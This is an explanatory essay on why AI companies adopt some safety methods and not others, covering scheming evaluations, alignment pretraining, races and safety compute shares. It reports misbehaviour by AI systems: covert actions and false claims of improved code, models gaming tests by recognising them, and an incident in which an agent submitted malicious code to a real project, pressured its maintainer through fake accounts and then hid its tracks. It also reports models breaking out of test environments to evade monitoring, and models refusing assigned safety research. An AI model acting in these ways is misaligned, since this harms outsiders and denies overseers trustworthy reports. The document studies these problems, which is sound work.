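Sellers have little reason to pay for quality that buyers cannot judge, as the economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 about used cars. Suppose two companies sell equally capable agents for $1,000 a month, and one spends $50 a month per customer removing a hidden failure. If customers can't tell the agents apart, that company must either accept $50 less profit per customer or charge $1,050 and lose customers to its rival.

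### Training against covert actions

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to *scheme*, or pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. Nobody can observe an aim directly, so they measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

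Researchers trained versions of o3 and o4-mini with *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to read written rules and reason about them before it acts. The rules ban covert actions and strategic deception. If the model is unsure whether an action breaks the rules, it must assume that it does, and if it cannot do a task within the rules, it must refuse and tell someone. The researchers hoped that a model that reasons from principles would behave well in new situations instead of just hiding its deception better.

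To check this, other researchers independently built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The improvement was smaller in conversations resembling ordinary use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. In a typical case, a model claims to have improved a user's code when it has not. OpenAI warns that the two sets of figures come from different methods, and says it does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller.

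One possible reason is that the models recognised the tests. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from its chain of thought, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. The training had also made this reasoning more likely.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of the tests it recognises and 20% of those it takes to be real work. If it recognises one test in five, its measured rate is:

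0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%

If training then does nothing except raise recognition to four tests in five, the rate becomes:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

The score has improved by about two-thirds, but the model would behave just as badly in real work. Models recognizing tests probably doesn't explain the whole improvement in the OpenAI study, since deception also fell by more than half on the realistic conversations. But ordinary reinforcement learning for capability also made the models more aware of tests, so this problem was likely to grow.

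OpenAI's announcement includes no before-and-after scores for maths, coding or other ordinary work, so it does not show what alignment tax, if any, the rules impose. They could well impose one, because a model that treats every doubtful case as a violation will sometimes stop and ask for help when the customer would rather it carried on.

This training makes AI somewhat more useful, because customers want to know whether their code really works. The rest of its benefit is only to safety. For example, removing a model's concealed long-term aim makes the model safer but no better at today's tasks.

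### Alignment pretraining

Developers can also try to influence a model's behaviour before post-training begins. Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. A model trained on this text may learn to associate AI with misbehaviour, and then misbehave when it is trained to be an AI assistant. *Alignment pretraining* aims to counter that association by adding text about AI systems that behave well.

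To test the idea, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The baseline model learned from ordinary web text, and a second learned from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two had the baseline's text plus AI-written documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other. In the positive ones, the AI often considers a harmful action and explains why it rejects it.

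The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and chooses whether the successor will be loyal to the developer's goals or to the model's own. Most of the questions were based on articles and similar sources, and the added documents covered scenarios like those in the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover.

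| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The benefit lasted after all the models went through the same post-training. When they were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline.

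The model trained on text about misbehaving AI also did better than the baseline after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. So models do not simply adopt the behaviour described in their training data, and a developer that removed every description of bad AI might lose something useful.

The alignment tax was small. After post-training, the baseline averaged 49% on seven capability tests, and the model with good examples averaged 45%. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training reduced the tax to two points and kept most of the benefit. Losses on some tests were larger. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, the score fell from 66% to 55% with good examples throughout training, and to 63% with them only at the end. Each model was trained only once,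 so some of these differences may be due to chance.

This method is about as separable as a training method can be, since stories about honest AI do not teach a model to write better code. The main doubt is whether it works for large agents. The experiment used small models without reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and it tested them on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than working for hours with tools. The added documents also failed to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area starts to misbehave in others.

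### Removing dangerous knowledge

Data filtering can also remove knowledge that would help someone cause a disaster. This makes the model less able to help with a particular kind of harm, whatever its aims or its user's aims, but it does not make the model better behaved.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models the same size as those in the alignment pretraining study, which took its baseline from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers filtered out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, and found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. This matters most for open models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them to stop refusing.

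However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information they received, for instance through a search tool. A model that understands general biology can use a paper it reads without having memorised it. Filtering therefore protects less well when a model is an agent with web access than when it works alone.

Filtering training data is also hard to reverse for selected customers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives vetted life scientists and security professionals access to a model that it does not release publicly. A company can relax a classifier for a vetted scientist within minutes, but it would have to retrain the model to add knowledge that was filtered out.

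Filtering might even help against concealed aims. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a chain of thought could help a model detect when someone is reading its reasoning. Customers would lose almost nothing if developers removed those descriptions.

### Tests that change no model

Evaluating a model for dangerous behaviour does not change the model, so the evaluation's value depends on how people use the result. A company can use it to decide whether to release the model, delay it or retrain it.

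Some evaluations test for failures that would harm only the developer. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to do the research. The lab would notice a refusal at once, whereas subtle sabotage could lead it to false conclusions about its next model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that ran these tests, has since added a version that starts a model partway through an act of sabotage to see whether it continues.

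Doubts about a model's safeguards can hurt a company's business. In the summer of 2026, according to Jones, the Trump administration banned exports of an earlier generation of Claude Mythos after the US Department of Commerce raised concerns that people could get round its guardrails. The administration later restored access. But a company can still choose which outsiders test its models before release. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had skipped that step. Anthropic said only a set of US organisations had access to the model at that stage.

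### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, a routine UK AISI test exposed a failure that customers could not have seen. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure everything the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

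In ten of these runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 actions occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

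The set-up contributed to this, because some prompts wrongly led the agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, and AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Earlier tests had given little warning of the incident. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of attempts, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8, so two models that look alike on a general assessment can evidently behave very differently under pressure. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit, however,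 and its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

The researchers also replayed the incident without internet access. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more evidence, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

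A model could therefore have passed a test made up of questions and still behaved very differently when carrying out tasks. This is another reason to be cautious about the two-option questions used to measure the effects of alignment pretraining.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. But a human who used such assistants would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which also let the model carry on. Such reasoning can mislead monitors too, because it makes a harmful act look like a permitted part of the exercise.

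Newer Claude models did much better on the simulated challenges. Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also far more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 had considered in only 2% of attempts. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognizing the test.

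### What the discovery cost Anthropic

Anthropic had described the two underlying faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, in earlier system cards. They disrupted its work much more once they affected real people. Besides pausing higher-risk training, Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own hacking tests. At the end of August, some training environments still needed human review.

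Anthropic also built a classifier that detects when an agent tries to break out of a test, blocks the action and alerts a member of staff. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to blocking internet access by default, checking that each challenge is solvable, and stating the limits as instructions. They can write "You should not access the internet" but not "You do not have internet access", because a model that is told it has no access may conclude that any connection it finds is fake.

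Product engineers began moving to security work in April, before the incidents, so the incidents did not cause the move. Most teams had met their goals by early summer.

The incidents mainly took up staff time and delayed training, and customers did not cause these losses. AISI had tested a configuration that was not on sale, so the result gave most customers little reason to change supplier. Public disclosure made the failure damaging even though the market had not penalized it.

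### Whether reliable agents need this work anyway

One view is that AI companies will do this work without outside pressure, because their business customers want agents they can trust with important jobs. An agent that convinces itself that a real maintainer is simulated might also convince itself that a customer's live database is a test copy, and delete it. Preventing such mistakes is worth more to a business than a more entertaining chatbot.

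An experiment by Anthropic supports this view. The company trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much. This fits the earlier finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues, so closing loopholes to improve code may also prevent failures that no customer has seen. Anthropic had frozen changes to its environments for about a month in April, before the incidents, and flagged more than 10% of those in use for repair.

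The opposing view is that the market rewards only the part of this work that customers can see. UK AISI attributes the attack partly to the agent's persistence in looking for ways to reach a difficult goal. Customers like persistence, and developers train for it. A customer sees that the agent finished the job but may not see what it did to outsiders in the process. A company with a limited research budget can also expect a surer return from making its model faster or cheaper.

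The first view is more convincing where a hidden failure has the same cause as a visible defect, as with the faulty training environments. It is much weaker where customers would be just as satisfied if a failure were hidden as if it were removed. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has stopped scheming can look the same from the outside as one that has learned to scheme better. A customer comparing results from the simulated hacking challenges would prefer the newer model, Opus 5.5, to Mythos 5, even if Opus 5.5 had only become better at recognising tests.

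## Why labs adopt some methods and leave others

Companies do some safety work that their customers will never notice. How much they do depends on what it costs them, who is pressing them to do it, and how close their rivals are.

### A limited budget for safety

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a simple way to think about these decisions. In this model, a developer has a safety budget, which is the most usefulness it will give up for safety. It reduces risk as much as it can within that budget.

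Suppose the budget is 10 points of usefulness and the developer has three methods to choose from:

| Method | Cut in risk | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, such as better grading | 2 | +3 |
| B, such as a safeguard classifier | 4 | −5 |
| C, such as human review of an agent's actions | 5 | −10 |

A developer indifferent to safety adopts only A, because A improves the product. A developer that uses its whole budget well adopts A and C, which together cut risk by 7 at a net cost of 7, since the gain from A offsets part of the cost of C. B reduces risk more per point of cost than C does, but A and B together would cut risk by only 6. Adopting all three would cost 12, which is over the budget.

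Someone who wants more safety can improve the methods or raise the budget. If researchers reduce the cost of B from 5 to 3, all three methods fit within the budget and the total cut rises from 7 to 11. Raising the budget from 10 to 12 has the same effect. Promoting A has no effect in this example because every developer already uses it.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends making safe designs perform better and measuring their safety benefits and drawbacks on tasks as close as possible to real use. A company that has never measured a method's drawbacks may reject it based on a guess.

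Redwood Research describes two kinds of developer with a limited budget for safety. One fully shares the concerns about safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. The other cares much less about the risk and makes concessions only to people with leverage over it, such as valuable employees who might quit. Evidence that the danger is real can persuade a developer that had underestimated it to increase its budget.

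Capability research can give a hurried developer more time for safety work by lengthening its lead over rivals. Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker in practice, because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires and conversation.

### When the pressure comes from outside

In the model, whoever is pushing for safety chooses the measures well. Regulators, the public and poorly informed staff may not, and a company under pressure from them will do whatever satisfies them most cheaply. If a regulator can check that B is running but cannot verify C, the developer will probably choose A and B, which satisfies the regulator at a net cost of 2 instead of 7 and leaves more risk. If a well-written policy document would satisfy the regulator, the developer may leave out B as well.

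Redwood Research suggests judging a measure partly by its political feasibility. It is easier to get a measure adopted if outsiders can understand it, check it and find allies who want it. This is partly why Redwood is interested in control protocols such as monitoring, which outsiders can evaluate more reliably than a model's alignment.

In principle, a legal cap on total risk would solve the problem, because each company would look for the cheapest way to actually reduce risk. The post argues that this is unlikely to happen. It predicts that companies will run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and that a government that believed such figures would do something far more drastic than set a cap. A company that met the cap would probably have done so because its risk was assessed inaccurately.

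Budgets can also change quickly, as OpenAI's did after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

### How a race reduces precautions

A developer that would otherwise accept C may decide not to if a rival is close behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

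Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

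s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

In a model of a race to build AI, each team chooses a safety level s equal to μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to safety, n is the number of teams, and e is the enmity between them. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose s = 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk disappears.

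When two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Halving how much safety slows a team is equivalent to doubling μ, and with μ = 2 the two hostile teams in the first example choose complete safety. In this model, therefore, safety methods that slow teams less reduce risk. But the race is very stylised, with a single winner, a single choice of s, and no reward for building something more powerful than a team needs to win.

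UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. Firms may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them whether or not they had joined the race.

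People in a laboratory game behaved similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical model of races between states, however, finds that a laggard in a moderately hostile race does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

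### When cheaper safety leads to more risk-taking

Robert Trager and four co-authors concluded in a 2022 working paper that an inexpensive safety method may not reduce the overall danger from AI. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains why. If researchers found an inexpensive way to align many AI systems and told every company about it, systems of the same capability would be safer. But competition would give each company a strong reason to build a more capable system than it had dared to before, and the added danger could cancel the whole benefit.

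Economists call this *risk compensation*, and a well-known 1975 study found it among drivers, who responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. It does not require competition. *Notes on risk compensation* works through a case with a single lab, which in its simplest form chooses a level of capability C to maximise:

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first factor is the probability of avoiding disaster. It falls as the capability of the lab's AI, C, increases, and rises with S, the amount of safety work other people have done. The second factor is what the lab gains if there is no disaster. Disaster counts as zero, and a world without AI is worth k to the lab. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or no AI at all if S is smaller than k.

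If k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the chance of avoiding disaster is exp(−0.5), or 61%. If outsiders double the safety work to S = 4, the lab chooses C = 3, and the chance falls to exp(−0.75), or 47%. The extra safety work makes disaster more likely because it makes a much bolder project worth attempting. Something similar happened in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes overall.

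The result depends on the lab always benefiting from more capability. If there is no benefit to raising C above 1, doubling the safety work leaves C unchanged and raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 61% to 78%. Similarly, once flying was safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, because passengers gain very little from riskier flying.

Modeling Cooperation makes the same exception for companies at a "performance boundary", where more capability would be prohibitively expensive. A company that ignores safety may already be building the most capable system it can, so it cannot respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. A fairly careful company has been holding back, and a small safety improvement may encourage it to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that better safety would increase total risk in practice,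 because that requires restrictive assumptions, but it is much more plausible that added risk-taking would cancel part of the safety gain.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain is lost when labs respond by racing faster. The model has three labs and starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. In the model, however, the labs raise the share of their computing used for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the safety gain. The scenario is assumed, and its 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, but it illustrates how an improvement can keep most of its value even when every lab speeds up in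 response.

### What outside money should pay for

Guest and colleagues want governments and foundations to favour separable work when they fund safety research, because companies will pay for the rest and coupled work can speed up the AI race. They add that developers can easily see when a model has become more useful, but struggle to see when the risk of a catastrophe has fallen. If companies have neglected an area for this reason, more easy discoveries should remain there.

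They don't object to all coupled work. A funder with a large budget may run out of strongly separable projects, and the best remaining project may also improve the product.

Other people look for methods with a "negative alignment tax", or for "alignment windfalls", which are investments that help with alignment and also raise a company's profits within about a year. They argue that a method helps only if developers use it. No law required RLHF, but it spread through the industry because it made products better. Companies under competitive pressure will drop expensive precautions first, and future competitors may care less about safety than today's leaders do.

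Methods that reduce performance might even do harm if only careful labs adopt them. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" means the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that, without regulation, cautious labs will use the new methods and slow down while reckless ones ignore them. A reckless lab is then more likely to take the lead. The argument is strongest for methods that reduce performance a lot, and hardly applies to one that reduces it by 1%.

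Those who favour separable work can reply that companies will discover a profitable method by themselves. But a company busy with its next release may overlook the method, and one that finds it may keep it secret, so outside researchers might make it available years sooner. Christiano and his critics disagreed on this same point about RLHF.

A more serious objection to windfalls is that a technique can spread widely without its safety benefit, because developers can often adopt only the part that makes a model more useful. OpenAI's first round of RLHF on GPT-4 produced a very helpful model that would assist with almost anything. Similarly, penalising only the reward hacks that graders catch may satisfy customers just as well as removing the tendency to hack.

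Separating the cost of inventing a method from the cost of using it makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A foundation can pay to invent a method, but the developer usually has to pay to use it. Outside money is therefore best spent on methods that add nothing to the product and cost almost nothing to run, because no company has a commercial reason to invent them and few have much reason to refuse them. Adding stories about well-behaved AI at the end of pretraining may be one such method, if it works in large models. Making an existing safeguard cheaper to run, as Anthropic did with its classifiers, is another.

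This does not help with precautions that are inherently expensive, such as delaying a model for months. For these, either the budget has to grow or every competitor has to accept the same rule.

### What companies publish

A company that finds a better safety method must also decide whether to share it with rivals. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in a research training programme, argues that companies may withhold important safety findings for commercial reasons, which it calls "safety hoarding". The post expresses confidence that leading labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why.

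Companies may have different commercial motives for withholding coupled and separable methods. Publishing a method that reliably reduces reward hacking would help competitors improve their products. Publishing a method that makes a model safer but is too expensive to use invites people to ask why the company isn't using it. A company might also withhold methods until stricter laws give an advantage to whoever can comply first, or to avoid describing a problem it has not solved.

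Labs may also have innocent reasons for not publishing their work. A small engineering improvement may not seem worth the time it takes to write a good paper. Publishing some findings would help attackers or speed up capabilities. A description of how developers test models might end up in the next model's training text.

Current and former employees give different accounts of how much research AI companies publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company published most of its work on extreme risks, though he thought his own experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, another former employee, described pushback against research that drew attention to those risks. According to the Financial Times in April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo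 on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and former staff said it had become cautious about helping competitors or making its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers said their company leaned towards publishing but weighed the effort and the commercial cost.

Companies publish methods that help their rivals. Anthropic described constitutional AI, which improves products, and later its cheaper classifiers, which could save a competitor money. OpenAI warned the industry against penalising "bad thoughts" in a chain of thought, a finding that doesn't embarrass any company and protects a monitoring method they all use. These papers show that an alignment method can be published even when it also makes AI more useful. Outsiders see only what a company releases, so the papers cannot show how much it holds back.

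Companies may share less of what they know about safety when it becomes a selling point. According to the post, Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but the public description of the agreement does not mention methods for dealing with them.

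Secrecy weakens the argument that alignment work that also makes AI more useful needs no outside funding. If one company develops a better grader and keeps it secret, other companies' customers don't benefit. A public project could give everyone the method, but everyone would also get the gain in usefulness.

In Gan's model, if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead by racing, and all of them would slow to the pace they would choose together. Publishing just one coupled method would not have this effect. Gan also notes that real releases come late, leave out private research and reach foreign competitors.

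### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

In 2023 Anthropic committed in writing to make unusually large sacrifices for safety if necessary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

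On 24 February 2026 the company removed that commitment. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the industry, a roadmap for safety work, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described a change from a fixed trigger for stopping to more flexible responses.

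Anthropic gave competition as one reason for narrowing its safety pledge. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Firstpost reported that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

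Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the change, replied that the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both views can be right, since the text allowed the revision, but a promise that lapses when competitors refuse to match it gives little protection in a race.

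Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is plausible but far from proven. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows almost to a halt, the other two also slow down. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a credible commitment to caution can slow rivals. However, Gan assumes that the labs are equally careful. If the most careful lab pauses, leaving the lead to the others could make things worse, as Anthropic feared. A company that believes it is the most careful also has an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion.

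The change also weakens the incentive to use cheaper safeguards, such as classifiers. Without a firm commitment to stop, a missing classifier is less of a threat to the product, so having one does less to help deployment. Anthropic still uses such safeguards, including the biology filters on Claude Fable 5, but it now has more freedom to decide how much protection is enough.

Anthropic did pause some of its training later in the year. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic therefore acted more cautiously than the February policy might have led readers to expect. OpenAI had paused first, which is consistent with restraint spreading between rivals, but Anthropic's own security incidents are enough to explain its summer pause.

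A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever a competitor gets too close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's own steps, and Lotz reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. The main agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in September. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but contains no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop new models.

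## How much of AI research spending goes to safety

A law requiring AI companies to spend more on safety would need a way to measure what they already spend. Spending could be measured in money, staff time or computing, and most proposals in 2026 use computing. Anthropic describes computing as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Counting chips is fairly easy, but deciding which uses of them count as safety work is much harder.

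### Anthropic's estimate of 6%

The best figure from a company comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the computing that Anthropic devoted to AI R&D during 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

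Anthropic defines safety work narrowly. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), says the 6% figure excludes work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the computing used to run safeguard classifiers. It presumably also excludes most preference training and work on better grading, although both can make models safer. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of safety research that can be separated from capability work than of everything Anthropic does for safety, and the company calls it conservative.

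Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so the share is a poor guide to its overall effort. The share also covers only a week, so a single large training run can distort it. If a company uses 6 units of computing for safety and 94 for other R&D, then starts a training run that needs another 50, its safety share falls from 6% to 4% with no change in its safety research.

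News reports disagree about what a second number in the announcement, 12%, measures. 凤凰网 reports it as the share of computing for AI-driven research that goes to safety. EconoTimes reports it as the share of all R&D computing that goes to AI-driven research. Only the first reading concerns safety spending, so 12% is not a reliable upper estimate of Anthropic's safety share.

Anthropic's figure is hard to compare with other companies'. Anthropic calls its measures prototypes and says that a comparison between labs would require a common method and independent checks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes for its economic model that safety typically gets 5% of all computing, capability research 50% and customers 45%. The only company figure it gives for comparison is Anthropic's. As a share of research computing alone, the assumed figure is 9% (5 out of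 55), about one and a half times Anthropic's 6%.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference being monitored, but this figure measures the overhead of running a safeguard, not the share of research spending that goes to safety.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a much larger share, 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a "Superalignment" team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike.

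Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have shrunk as a share of the company's total computing, because it covered only the computing OpenAI had "to date". A company that starts with 100 units of computing and doubles its supply every year has 800 units in the fourth year. Setting aside 20 units a year would use 20% of its computing in the first year but only 2.5% in the fourth. A promise of a fixed share of future computing would have required far more computing.

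The pledge is sometimes compared with other proposals. Gan cites Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that companies should spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. That target is a share of the whole budget, including salaries, while the pledge is a share of computing only, so a company could be close to one target and far from the other.

### How the definition sets the number

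*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capability as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. This includes running experiments to improve algorithms, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and using AI agents to help with any of these.

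Their illustrative disclosure divides a company's computing into 100 units:

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64 |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4 |
| Serving customers | 19 |
| Serving customers, where the results also feed into training | 2 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 |
| Idle | 7 |

From these figures, a company could report several different safety shares:

| What counts as safety | Calculation | Safety share |
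|---|---|---|
| Non-capabilities R&D, out of all computing | 4 / 100 | 4% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, out of all R&D | 4 / 68 | 5.9% |
| The same, with safeguard classifiers added to both sides | 8 / 72 | 11.1% |
| Non-capabilities R&D plus 8 units of coupled work, out of all R&D | 12 / 68 | 17.6% |
| All of these, with classifiers added to both sides | 16 / 72 | 22.2% |

The company does the same work in every row, but its safety share rises more than fivefold because the rows differ in which work counts as safety and which total it is divided by. The 8 units of coupled work are hypothetical, but a company that trains its graders to catch reward hacking could easily have that much.

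The 5.9% in the second row is close to Anthropic's 6%, and both exclude coupled work. But Dean and Larsen's figure is an example rather than a measurement. "Non-capabilities" also does not quite mean "safety", because some product development has little effect on capability. A company could spend all 4 units on a better interface and still report 5.9%.

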